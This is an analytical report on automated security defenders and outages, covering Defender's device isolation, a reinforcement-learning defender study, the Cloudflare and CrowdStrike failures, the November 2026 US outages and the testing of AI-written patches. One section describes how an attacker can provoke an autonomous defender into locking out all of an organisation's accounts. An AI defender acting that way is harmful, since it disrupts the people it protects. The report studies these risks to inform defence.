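Microsoft Defender is a family of security products. One of its functions, automatic attack disruption, contains attacks without waiting for a person. In May 2026, Microsoft began a public trial of automatic device isolation, a new action within this function. In August 2026, Microsoft described one isolation at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team.

A user at QNET had opened a malicious file. It ran mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse, and the program fetched more malicious code from the attacker's server.

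| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | Two detections within the same second: one of suspicious commands, the other of an overall pattern typical of real attacks |
| 09:25:02 | After correlating the alerts, Defender selects isolation, having found malicious code running on one machine and no sign of movement to others |
| 09:25:16 | Defender starts the isolation procedure |
| 09:25:28 | The machine is off the network, 128 seconds after the first alert |

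Reaching the decision took 102 of the 128 seconds, and carrying it out took 26. If an analyst had received the evidence at 09:25:02 and taken a minute to approve the isolation, the total would have been just over three minutes. Microsoft argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal passwords and gain lasting access. That is possible, but the risk comes mostly from analysts being asleep or busy, since one who was ready to answer would have added little delay.

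Isolation blocks the machine's network traffic but leaves its connection to Microsoft's security services open, so analysts can still investigate. Customers can also exempt services of their choice. The machine automatically returns to the network after a time limit, which Microsoft does not specify in its account of the case, and staff can release it earlier. For now the action applies only to workstations, as iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* also reports. A mistaken isolation should therefore interrupt one person's work for a while, although at a utility the workstation might be the one an operator uses to supervise the pumps.

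Microsoft chose to publish this case, and the 128-second figure makes the product look slightly better than it was. The 128 seconds are counted from the first alert, but Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the attacker may have had nearly an hour before the alert. Microsoft also writes that isolation came before the second batch of malicious code could establish itself, but its timeline has that code already running and preparations for a lasting foothold begun by the first alert. No further malicious activity appeared after the isolation, which suggests that it worked.

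The two detection engines, which Microsoft calls independent, both responded to the same activity on the same machine in the same second. An unusual but legitimate script could presumably set off both, much as the contractor's holiday did.

### What 99 per cent precision means in practice

According to Microsoft, Defender isolates a device only when its verdict reaches a confidence threshold that the company maintains at 99 per cent precision. At that precision, about one isolation in a hundred is a mistake, so an organisation with 500 isolations a year should expect about five mistaken ones. If the mistakes were independent, most years would have between two and nine. In practice they may cluster, because new office software that resembles an attack could lead Defender to isolate several machines on the same day.

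The 99 per cent figure comes from Microsoft, which sells the product. Microsoft bases it on real customer data and uses machine learning, correlation across its products and expert review to judge which verdicts were correct. It also tries new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely. These precautions are sensible, but if the detector and the machine learning used to check it make the same mistake, and the experts miss it, Microsoft would count a mistaken isolation as a success.

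Average precision across many customers may also be too high an estimate for a hospital that attackers seldom target. Suppose a typical customer has 495 correct isolations and five mistaken ones in a year, a precision of 99 per cent. A hospital using the same software, with as much odd but harmless activity and a tenth as many attacks, would have about 50 correct isolations and the same five mistaken ones, so its precision would be about 91 per cent.

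### A learned defender against a hand-written rule

Tests of detectors usually measure wrong verdicts but not the damage caused by the response. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The test network had 37 virtual machines and ran in the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. It represented the network of a fictional organisation, which used it to track maintenance, order spare parts and store salaries. Simulated staff sent emails, opened files and logged in to other machines, producing the kind of harmless activity that real defenders also encounter.

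The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses and carries out attacks automatically. Lore kept to the fastest path towards the payroll server in its narrow setting, while in its wide setting it picked targets more randomly and could use more techniques. Each run lasted two hours. The defender checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and could then switch off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait.

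An outside party involved in designing the network rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). At each step, the defender's cost was:

cost = sum of (C + I) over machines the attacker controls + sum of A over machines switched off + half the sum of A over machines blocked

For an ordinary staff computer, C was 2 and both I and A were 5. Each step therefore added a penalty of 7 if the attacker controlled the computer, 5 if the defender had switched it off, and 2.5 if the defender had blocked it. The defender had no command to reverse either action, so a mistaken one added to the penalty at every step until the run ended.

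A defender can use these numbers to work out how sure it needs to be before acting. Suppose that blocking a staff computer reliably keeps the attacker out, and that the attacker would otherwise control it for as long as the block lasts. Blocking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a takeover is above 2.5 ÷ 7, or about 36 per cent. For switching the computer off, the figure is 5 ÷ 7, or about 71 per cent. If most alerts are false, acting on every one does more harm than good.

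The hand-written rule took a defensive action whenever an alert matched a known attack step. Nyberg and colleagues compared it with two agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions keep the penalty low. Both trained in a simulator, one with perfect alerts and the other with false-alert and missed-alert rates of 1 per cent each. The researchers also tested a defender that did nothing, and gave the same task to five people with experience of reading security logs. The automated defenders, including the one that did nothing, completed 134 runs, about 30 each.

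The table gives average costs with simulated staff at work, so lower numbers are better. The figures in brackets are the damage from the attack and the damage from the defence.

| Defender | Narrow attacker | Wide attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2,883 (2,883 / 0) | 10,875 (10,875 / 0) |
| Hand-written rule | 9,525 (1,479 / 8,046) | 12,157 (2,050 / 10,107) |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 13,205 (1,435 / 11,770) | 14,270 (1,815 / 12,456) |
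| Agent trained on imperfect alerts | 5,812 (1,655 / 4,157) | 8,597 (3,032 / 5,565) |
| People | 2,956 (2,141 / 815) | 2,875 (1,806 / 1,069) |

Against the narrow attacker, all three automated defenders (the rule and both agents) limited the attack, but they disabled so many machines that they caused more damage than the attack would have if left alone. Against the wide attacker, the agent trained on imperfect alerts was the only automated defender that did better than doing nothing, and its results varied a lot from run to run. Human defenders facing the same attacker had about a third of that agent's total damage.

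Only the reinforcement-learning agent trained on imperfect alerts defended the network more efficiently than the rule, although the paper's abstract credits the reinforcement-learning agents in general with doing so. The other agent did worse than the rule against both attackers, with and without simulated staff. Practice with unreliable alerts seems to have helped the better agent by teaching it to hold back. It waited at 94 per cent of its decisions, compared with 88 per cent for the rule and 85 per cent for the other agent.

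False alerts explain much of the cost. When Nyberg and colleagues ran the network with no attacker, the chance of a false alert at each check averaged 1.7 per cent for each attack step that the system tracked, and 3.3 per cent with simulated staff present. A two-hour run contains 240 checks, so at the higher rate each attack step would produce about eight false alerts. Adding staff to the runs against the narrow attacker raised costs by 80 per cent for the better agent, 101 per cent for the rule and 109 per cent for the other agent. The attack also did more damage against the rule and the other agent, possibly because the attacker gained time while the defenders dealt with false alerts.

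The ranking depends on the weight given to each kind of harm, and this scenario weighted lost availability heavily. Nyberg and colleagues estimate that the damage from the narrow attack would have to count for roughly 30 per cent more before any of the automated defenders was worth using. That fits the runs without simulated staff, but with staff present, the averages in the table imply that the damage would have to count for more than three times as much. Such a weighting might be realistic for an organisation with very secret data, but it is less likely at a waterworks, where availability comes first.

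The comparison also favors people over the machines. There were only five participants, and each had just one small network to watch for two hours. Night-shift staff with a thousand alerts to read would do worse.

Some of the problems Nyberg and colleagues had while building the experiment would be serious in a real service. Their first version of the blocking action cut a machine off from the whole network, including the monitoring system, so the defender received no more alerts from the machine it had flagged as suspicious. Microsoft's isolation avoids this by keeping the security connection open. Nyberg and colleagues also gave the defender a command to remove user accounts, but Lore usually took over a machine's main administrator account, and removing that account broke the machine. Sometimes a command failed because the alert system's queues were full, and the defender continued as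 if it had worked.

### The Azure outage of July 2024

Ending a defensive action can also cause an outage. On 30 July 2024, a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack flooded parts of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with traffic from many computers at once. The targets included Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic to websites and programs in the cloud. Microsoft's first statement, quoted in the BBC's *Microsoft says cyber-attack triggered latest outage*, suggested that an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it".

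Microsoft's preliminary review, reproduced in Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024), corrects that account. The attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC. Microsoft's automatic protection diverted the traffic through its filtering system, and customers noticed very little. The outage began at 11:45, an hour after the attack ended, as the protection was returning traffic to its normal routes.

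At one site in Europe, a local power cut had disrupted the system that controls the protection, so the routes there did not change back. European traffic kept passing through the filters, which would have been harmless by itself. But an unrelated, previously unnoticed configuration error sent traffic from outside Europe to the same filters. The filters became congested, and customers in several regions had slow or failed connections.

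Microsoft's monitors detected the problem within two minutes. Engineers rerouted traffic, which fixed most of it by 13:58, but a few connections kept failing until 19:43. Azure's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) attributes these failures to a device in Europe that kept attracting traffic after the control system had commanded it to stop. Engineers identified it at 16:15 and tried to repeat the command, but they could not reach the device, so they removed it from the network.

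The outage affected some public services, mostly their websites. The BBC reported that Cambridge Water had problems with its online accounts and payments, not with the water supply. The courts service for England and Wales had trouble with "multiple online services", and some customers of the bank NatWest could not open its web pages. ABC News' *Microsoft says that a cyberattack triggered the hours-long outage impacting Azure customers* says the disruption was scattered and that many of those affected found workarounds or regained service within hours.

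The automated protection made the consequences of the attack worse, but only after it had stopped the attack. Microsoft's review does not mention machine learning, so this is evidence about automated protection in general. An AI defender that reroutes traffic would depend on the same kind of control system and could get stuck in the same way.

Microsoft has since corrected the configuration so that a problem with the protection in one region can't spread to others. It also planned better monitoring for cases where the protection loses contact with its control system but keeps handling traffic. Any autonomous defender needs similar monitoring, because operators can't call it off if it stops receiving commands.

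### Provoking the defender

An attacker may be able to interrupt a service by triggering the automated security system that guards it. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a paper for the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how an attacker can deliberately cause high-confidence detections so that the system cuts off the organisation's own staff. Enriquez tested this on Microsoft Defender in a small mock company network with 18 accounts. The software disabled all 18, including the administrator's, which left the network's central directory inaccessible, according to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

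An attacker can use the defender to interrupt a service only if the defender can act without approval, the attacker can imitate what the defender treats as strong evidence, and there is no effective limit on the combined effect of the defender's actions. High precision gives little protection, because an attacker really is present and each verdict may be reasonable. Disabling one suspect account is a good response to an intrusion, but disabling every account causes the disruption the intruder wanted. Enriquez argues that such systems do not consistently consider how their actions affect the organisation as a whole.

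Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers could use a poorly configured defender to lock out administrators and delay the response. Confusion among analysts can add to the delay. Enriquez describes an incident from spring 2025 in which an employee entered a password on a fraudulent website. Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not realise that Defender had imposed these restrictions, so they thought the attack was spreading and called in the security leadership. Defender's first response was correct, and nobody had set out to provoke it.

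The test shows that deliberate provocation is possible, but it used one small laboratory network, so it can't show how often provocation would succeed elsewhere. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but a spokesperson told CSO Online that customers should keep automatic disruption on and make selective exceptions, because even a few extra minutes can be damaging in a real attack. That is reasonable advice for most office networks, but it requires customers to choose the exceptions before an attack.

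One remedy is to limit how many actions the defender can take per hour. If the defender in the test could have disabled only three accounts an hour, 15 of the 18 would still have worked an hour later. A cap also limits the damage from faulty data, as in the Entra lockouts, because it works whatever the cause of the error. But a real attack may spread to more accounts than the cap allows, or an attacker may use up the allowance on unimportant accounts first. When the defender reaches the cap, it should call a person and continue with milder actions, such as asking for a second proof of identity.

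Another remedy is to prevent the system from disabling the accounts that people need for recovery. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* explains how customers can exempt accounts, groups of devices and internet addresses, but advises against it because exemptions weaken protection. The objection is sound, since an account that the system can't disable is more useful to an attacker. Exempting a few emergency accounts is still worth the risk if staff never use them for daily work and any login immediately alerts several people.

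Several of Microsoft's automation levels for groups of devices are labelled "Semi" and require approval for some or all repairs. Microsoft notes that attack disruption can still carry out containment without approval at these levels, which an administrator might not expect. To exempt a group from attack disruption, the administrator has to select "no automated response", which also switches off automated investigation for those devices.

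Independent confirmation is harder for an attacker to get around, as long as it comes from a source the attacker does not control. A phone call to the account's owner, or a control-room record of why the contractor logged in, adds much more than a third alert about the same suspicious commands. Confirmation takes time, so it makes sense to require it only when more damage is at stake. The defender might disable the first suspect account at once but need confirmation before disabling a fifth, or any administrator's account.

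## When security updates cause the outage

Caps on a defender's actions and exemptions for emergency accounts help only while the defender is working. A faulty update can break every copy of it at once, even when no attack is under way. The best evidence comes from detailed reports security companies have published about their own failures. Evidence on the US outages of November 2026 is more limited and consists mostly of short statements and anonymous sources. Evidence on patches written by AI comes from a competition and a laboratory benchmark.

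### Why one fault reaches so many machines

A common-mode failure is one fault that disables many systems at once because they share a component or an update. Buying a spare, the usual remedy for unreliable equipment, doesn't help if the spare shares the same component or update.

Suppose the water company runs two copies of its defender on separate gateways, so that traffic can use either. Each copy is down 0.1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down for one millionth of the time, or about half a minute a year. But if 5 per cent of each copy's downtime comes from faulty updates that hit both at once, both are down for about 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 millionths, of the time, which is nearly half an hour a year. A third copy that took the same updates would barely reduce this.

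Security tools are unusually prone to this kind of failure. To stop malicious software, they hold high privileges and often run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer. Many also inspect each network request before passing it on, so when they stop, the traffic may stop too. And because attackers keep changing their methods, vendors send out new detection data many times a day, often to all customers at once. If a vendor first tested an update on a few customers for a month, as an accounting software company can, its other customers would remain exposed to whatever the update was meant to catch.

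### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare's Bot Management filter caused the company's worst outage since 2019. Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Bot Management uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person, so that website owners can block requests that look automated. The company published a detailed account of the outage the same day (Cloudflare, 2025).

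The model judges a request by a set of individual traits, called features. It reads the list of features from a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to every machine in its network. The file went wrong in four steps:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database behind the file. The change was meant to improve security and reliability, by letting the database apply limits to each user separately so that one bad query could not affect others.
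2. The query that builds the file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant. Until then it could see only one set of columns. After the change it also saw the underlying set, so it returned duplicates.
3. The duplicates increased the list from about 60 features to more than 200. The program that reads the file reserves memory in advance, for at most 200.
4. The code that checked this limit had no way of dealing with a file that exceeded it. The program crashed, and visitors got error pages.

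(Cloudflare also writes that the file doubled in size, which would have produced only about 120 features. The post doesn't explain the difference.)

Cloudflare had trusted a file it made itself, and this was the weakness. Among other remedies, it planned to check such files as strictly as it checks input from users. The model's outputs were not at fault, and the limit of 200 was a sensible precaution, set at more than three times what the model needed.

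Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that passes traffic on, and the effect on each website depended on which version it used. On the new proxy, the crash produced errors, so visitors could not reach the site at all. The old proxy did not crash, but it could no longer calculate scores and gave every request a zero, the score of an obvious bot. Websites with a rule to block bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, while websites that didn't use the score were unaffected.

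The old proxy's behaviour did less damage overall, but it is more worrying in one respect because it is harder to detect than a crash. A monitor that only counts crashes would show no problem with a filter that keeps running but classifies every visitor as a bot. If a hospital had a rule to block bots, the filter would have locked out patients, and the hospital's own server would have recorded no errors.

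### The attack that wasn't

Cloudflare's engineers at first thought they were under attack. An automated test detected the trouble at 11:31, and people began investigating a minute later. But the failures came and went, which internal errors rarely do. Engineers were updating the database gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the monitoring company's own measurements from outside Cloudflare, describes a service that could work at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and work again at 11:45.

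Engineers had two other reasons to suspect an attack. Attackers had recently been flooding sites with very large amounts of traffic, and Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time. That was a coincidence, but some engineers took it as a sign that somebody was attacking both Cloudflare and its status page. They tried rerouting traffic and limiting accounts, but neither could repair the faulty file.

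By 13:37, a little over two hours after the first errors, they were confident that the file was the cause. They stopped producing new files at 14:24 and sent an old, working one to the whole network at 14:30, which restored most traffic. The last services recovered at 17:06.

The episode illustrates the risk of letting an AI defender act on its own diagnosis. Experienced engineers with access to every internal record mistook a failure of their own security product for an attack. An AI defender seeing the same error rates, intermittent pattern and dead status page could easily have made the same mistake, and might have started blocking traffic or isolating machines within seconds. This is only a guess, since no such defender was involved.

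The outage also disrupted the tools people needed to deal with it. The login page for Cloudflare's customer dashboard relied on another Cloudflare product that had failed, so most customers who weren't already logged in could not change their settings. Debugging programs that gather information about each error used so much processing power that they slowed the traffic still getting through. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the dashboard again for most of an hour.

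Some customers bypassed Cloudflare by changing their internet address records so that visitors reached their servers directly. According to ThousandEyes, these changes began at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and became available again, though a connection from Tokyo took 112 milliseconds instead of 1.2. More seriously, sites that switched lost Cloudflare's filtering, some for a day or longer. An attacker who was watching would have known which sites had just lost this protection.

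### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

Cloudflare could repair thousands of machines by sending them one file. CrowdStrike's failure sixteen months earlier had a very similar cause, but people had to make most of the repairs by hand.

CrowdStrike's security program for Windows, the Falcon sensor, runs partly in the kernel. Between full releases, the company updates it with small "channel files" that describe suspicious behaviour. Channel File 291 covered the misuse of named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. According to CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, the crash occurred because the definition for this type of rule had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

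The mismatch had existed since February without causing harm, because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field and the sensor never had to read a value there. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a particular value in that field. The sensor tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory outside the list and crashed. Because the sensor was running in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

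CrowdStrike had a program that checked channel files before release, but that program also assumed there would be 21 values. The company tested full releases of the sensor in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. Neither safeguard applied to channel files, which went to everyone at once. The sensor's machine-learning models came with the full releases, so CrowdStrike released the AI models more cautiously than the hand-written rules.

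The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the file had affected 8.5 million Windows computers. That was fewer than 1 per cent of those in use, but enough to disrupt airlines, banks and hospitals in many countries.

Withdrawing the file did little to help computers that had already loaded it. They restarted, loaded the sensor early in the process and crashed again, usually before they could download a correction. Somebody had to start each one in a special recovery mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to enter a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations reportedly kept their keys on servers that had crashed as well. At fifteen minutes a machine, a hospital group with 2,000 crashed computers would need 500 hours of work, or 50 hours each for a team of ten. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days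 after the crash.

### McAfee, 21 April 2010

An update can also disable computers when the security software runs as designed but mistakes a legitimate file for malware. On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a file of virus descriptions, one of which matched svchost.exe, a legitimate program that runs many of Windows' background services. On computers with a common version of Windows XP, the antivirus software removed or quarantined svchost.exe, and the computers then lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. McAfee quickly released a corrected file, but computers without a network connection could not download it, so technicians had to repair the affected computers in person, as they did after the CrowdStrike outage in 2024.

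Of these three failures, McAfee's is the closest to what an AI defender might do, because a false positive led to an automatic action. If a newly retrained model wrongly flags a file that every computer has, the same error occurs on every computer within minutes. False-positive rates, such as the one in 10,000 in the earlier example, lead people to expect scattered errors instead, and an average measured before the update could not be used to predict this failure.

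### The US outages of 12–17 November 2026

In November 2026, a series of failures in the United States led people to suspect that AI had caused them. *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (EconoTimes, 2026) lists the explanations that most of the operators gave. *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays for major US banks* (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026) quotes the bank's spokesman on its failure. The table also includes what Microsoft and the air traffic contractor have published since.

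| Operator | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12–13 November | Email and other office services, for nearly 24 hours | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | Radio and radar links at 17 of 22 regional control centres, which grounded flights nationwide | Incompatible network equipment, after an upgrade to a telecommunications circuit |
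| Workday, which supplies personnel and payroll software | Access for a group of customers | A problem in its disaster-recovery system that left live data inconsistent |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Online banking and some payments | A software bug in hardware on the bank's own premises, "not cyber-related" |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Some internal systems | Scheduled routine maintenance |

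United Airlines also had an internal outage, which it resolved on 16 November. Other banks saw delays in payments to and from JPMorgan's customers, but Bussewitz and Sweet report that services at Bank of America and Citigroup were working. One real attack in the same week, on the web-testing company Optimizely, involved malicious code in some customers' web pages rather than an outage.

Two of the explanations have since become much more detailed. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated 20 November, attributes the failure to a defect that existed only in the configuration its email gateways used. The defect surfaced only when three conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three together. EconoTimes' *Microsoft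 Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026) reports that the defect was associated with an earlier software fix, and nobody observed any ill effects for more than three months after the fix began rolling out.

The gateway failure disrupted services including Microsoft Defender, the family of products that isolated the workstation at QNET. An organisation that relied on Microsoft for both email and security could have had trouble with both on the same day, a common-mode failure that few customers would think to plan for.

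On 30 November, the FAA's contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router for a flood of messages that overwhelmed the network. It said that replacing a copper line with fibre had made the problem worse. The FAA had not yet independently confirmed these findings, according to KSL's *Cause of FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified, contractor says*. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that the equipment maker HPE disputes part of this account. HPE says that the device L3Harris had installed worked exactly as configured, and that the request for a software change went to another manufacturer. The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, told Congress the next day that there had been "a bad installation and a bad configuration", along with an underlying design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined.

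### Were rushed patches to blame?

A patch is a software change that repairs a flaw. In 2026 AI models began finding flaws much faster than people had, and organisations hurried to repair them before attackers could use similar models to exploit them. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had found more than ten thousand flaws. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Mythos had exposed.

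Several statements, some stronger evidence than others, support the claim that this work caused some of the outages. On 17 November Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems". IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) adds that he called this preliminary, named no affected systems and established no common cause. A spokesperson for Warner's team went further, telling Forlini that badly implemented patches were linked to both the NSA outage and the "banking outages".

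The *Washington Sun*, a news outlet, reported that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress that AI patches caused the outages. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats the *Sun*'s quotation from a congressional official: "They're trying to push through a lot of patches all at once". That headline is much firmer than the evidence. The *Sun*'s report relied on three anonymous sources, according to Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026). The fact-checking site rated the claim about what Congress heard "misleading" because it conflicted with the official explanations, and rated the broader theory of AI-driven patching "unproven".

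However, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said officials had no evidence that the outages were connected to each other or to a malicious actor. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack, but he also said that new technology had overwhelmed very old computer systems, which is compatible with the patching theory.

The strongest support came a week later, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, spoke on the record about his own company. Betz (2026) reports in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* that on 24 November Moynihan attributed recent banking glitches to AI security patching in real time. It is not clear which glitches he meant. Forlini includes Bank of America among the banks that had outages that week, but the Associated Press had described the bank's services as working on the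 16th.

The theory does not fit the FAA's outage, which followed an upgrade of ageing network equipment. Bedford described replacing the old routers as ordinary business. The theory also fits Microsoft's outage poorly, because the software fix that played a part had been in place since the summer and the immediate trigger was heavy load. The JPMorgan and NSA outages are harder to judge. A "software bug" may arrive in a patch, and "scheduled routine maintenance" often consists of installing patches, so the official wording neither rules out nor confirms what Warner's spokesperson said. However, "scheduled routine" doesn't sound like rushed work.

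Rubio's statement and the patching theory could both be true. Two organisations that rush different patches into different systems in the same week can fail for similar reasons without sharing a faulty component. Nobody has identified a component or update that the November failures shared, so as a group they were not a common-mode failure in the sense that Cloudflare's and CrowdStrike's were.

In all of these accounts, AI found the flaws and people decided what to install and when. Even with patching in real time, a bank with 4,000 people working on patches evidently still relies on people for much of the work. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the weak point is that the person who approves a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. If he is right, human approval offers less protection than it appears to, because the person is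 no better placed than the AI to predict the consequences.

### How AI-written patches are tested

AI can also write the patch. The best-known public test of this is the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, so they knew what the systems should find.

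A system usually demonstrated a flaw by producing an input that crashed the program. The organisers scored a patch by applying it, rebuilding the program, and rerunning the input to check that it no longer caused a crash. They also tested the program's normal functions, to catch patches that removed the flaw by breaking something useful. Between them, the systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 of them.

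That was impressive, and AI models have improved a great deal since. But the checks can miss functions that a patch breaks. Suppose the water company's scheduling program crashes whenever a pump schedule has no end time, and an AI writes a patch that rejects all such schedules. The crashes stop, and the existing tests still pass because none of them includes a schedule without an end time. But during a flood, an operator who needs to run a pump until further notice can't schedule it.

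*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) tried three AI repair systems on 209 flaws in 20 software projects. For each flaw, human developers had written a new test specifying how the program should behave once repaired. More than 40 per cent of the AI patches that passed the usual checks (the crash had stopped and the program still passed the old tests) failed the developers' new test. Some of those failures were probably minor, since a test may require a particular convention. Others would matter to anyone who depended on the program, and the usual checks could not distinguish between the two.

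A patch can pass every test of its own program and still bring down a service, because a service consists of many programs and machines under a changing load. Microsoft's defect was harmless until three unrelated conditions occurred together. A test of a single program would have reproduced them only if somebody had thought of that combination.

A record of successful installations is also weaker evidence than it looks. The government has said that 68 devices similar to the one involved in the FAA's failure had been installed without trouble. If every installation carried the same risk, 68 successes in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A rate just below that would still mean dozens of failures among the 2,000 or so routers that the FAA is replacing. CrowdStrike was also falsely reassured by earlier rules of the same type,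 which had all worked because none of them used the 21st field.

### Patching fast or testing longer

The argument for speed is that attackers can exploit a known flaw until it is patched. Once a patch is public, they can compare the old software with the new to find the flaw, and AI makes that comparison quicker. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US non-profit, accepts that hurried fixes will break things. In Forlini's report, he compared the problem to a cracked bridge, where closing it for repairs is disruptive but a collapse would be worse. Governments have also been pushing for faster patching. According to the website Tech Jack Solutions, a June 2026 directive from the US agency CISA gives federal civilian agencies three days to patch the highest-risk flaws that AI could exploit.

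One argument for testing longer is that the risk of an outage grows with the number of patches. If each patch has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, somebody who installs one can reasonably ignore the risk, but a bank that installs 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one outage. Patches can also interfere with each other. Fifty patches form 1,225 possible pairs, and nobody tests them all. Jeff Collins, the head of another technology company, told Forlini that AI now finds flaws faster than people can test and install the patches.

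Which argument wins depends on the system. A week of testing is worthwhile if it prevents more expected damage than the extra week of exposure adds:

(fall in the chance of an outage) × (cost of an outage) > (chance of an attack during the week) × (cost of the attack)

Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance that a patch causes an outage from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The table uses invented figures to apply this to two systems at the water company.

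| | Customer website | Pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an outage | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Cost of a successful attack | $2 million | $10 million |
| Daily chance of an attack through the flaw | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Damage that a week of testing prevents | $750 | $75,000 |
| Damage that a week of exposure adds | $14,000 | $700 |

The company should patch the website at once but test the controller's patch first. The controller's daily chance of attack is low because it sits behind several barriers, though this is the least certain of the estimates. If attackers' AI made that chance ten times higher, a week of exposure would add $7,000, and testing first would still be the better choice. The chance would have to rise about a hundredfold for testing first and patching at once to cost the same. A three-day deadline would suit the website but not the controller, particularly as operators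 of such equipment often have to plan an outage weeks ahead.

A staged release partly avoids the choice. The vendor or operator installs a patch on a few machines and watches them before patching the rest. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1 per cent of the affected computers and waited an hour, roughly 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Staging works best for faults that appear immediately, as CrowdStrike's and Cloudflare's did. It would have caught Microsoft's only if the company had waited more than three months. The first machines also have to resemble the rest, and a waterworks may have no duplicate of its most important controller on which to test a patch.

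People in the industry disagree about how long the pressure will last. Steinhauer expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying problems. If so, extra staff may be enough to get them through a few bad months. Tangermann reports that Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode expects the race to continue as models improve. In that case, hiring more people to install patches would only shift the backlog to testing, and the money would be better spent on making tests faster and more like the live service.

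## How the harm depends on the asset

The water company's best choice was to patch its customer website at once but test the pump controller's patch first, because an outage of the controller would cost a hundred times as much as an outage of the website. Containment involves a similar choice, since cutting off a machine always does some harm and the amount varies enormously between machines. The measured evidence on this is thin, consisting mainly of one study of American hospitals during the CrowdStrike outage and Microsoft's descriptions of its own product. The methods for weighing the harm come from weather forecasting and safety engineering, and the worked examples use invented costs.

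### What makes an outage severe

Five features of an asset largely determine how much harm its loss does.

| Feature | Milder case | More severe case |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | A screen that displays pump speeds | The controller that sets them |
| How many services depend on it | One clerk's laptop | The directory that checks every login |
| How long they can do without it | Billing, which can wait a week | Emergency calls, which can't wait a minute |
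| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Emails arrive late | A patient misses a vital dose |
| Whether a substitute exists | One of two identical servers | The only controller at a remote pumping station |

The number of services that depend on a machine is easy to underestimate. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that isolating a server running Hyper-V, software that runs many virtual machines on one physical computer, also blocks the traffic of every virtual machine on it. An inventory might list that server as a single device.

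The harm from a mistaken containment also depends on how soon somebody reverses it. If the water company's reservoir holds six hours of water, a pump can stop for one hour without any customer noticing, but an eight-hour stop leaves homes without water.

Governments ask similar questions about whole organisations. The European Union's *CER directive* (2022), on the resilience of critical organisations, requires member states to consider how many people use a service, which other sectors depend on it, how severe and long a disruption could be, and the provider's market share. It gave them until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical organisations. The resulting lists are of limited use to an AI defender, because a critical hospital also owns hundreds of unimportant laptops.

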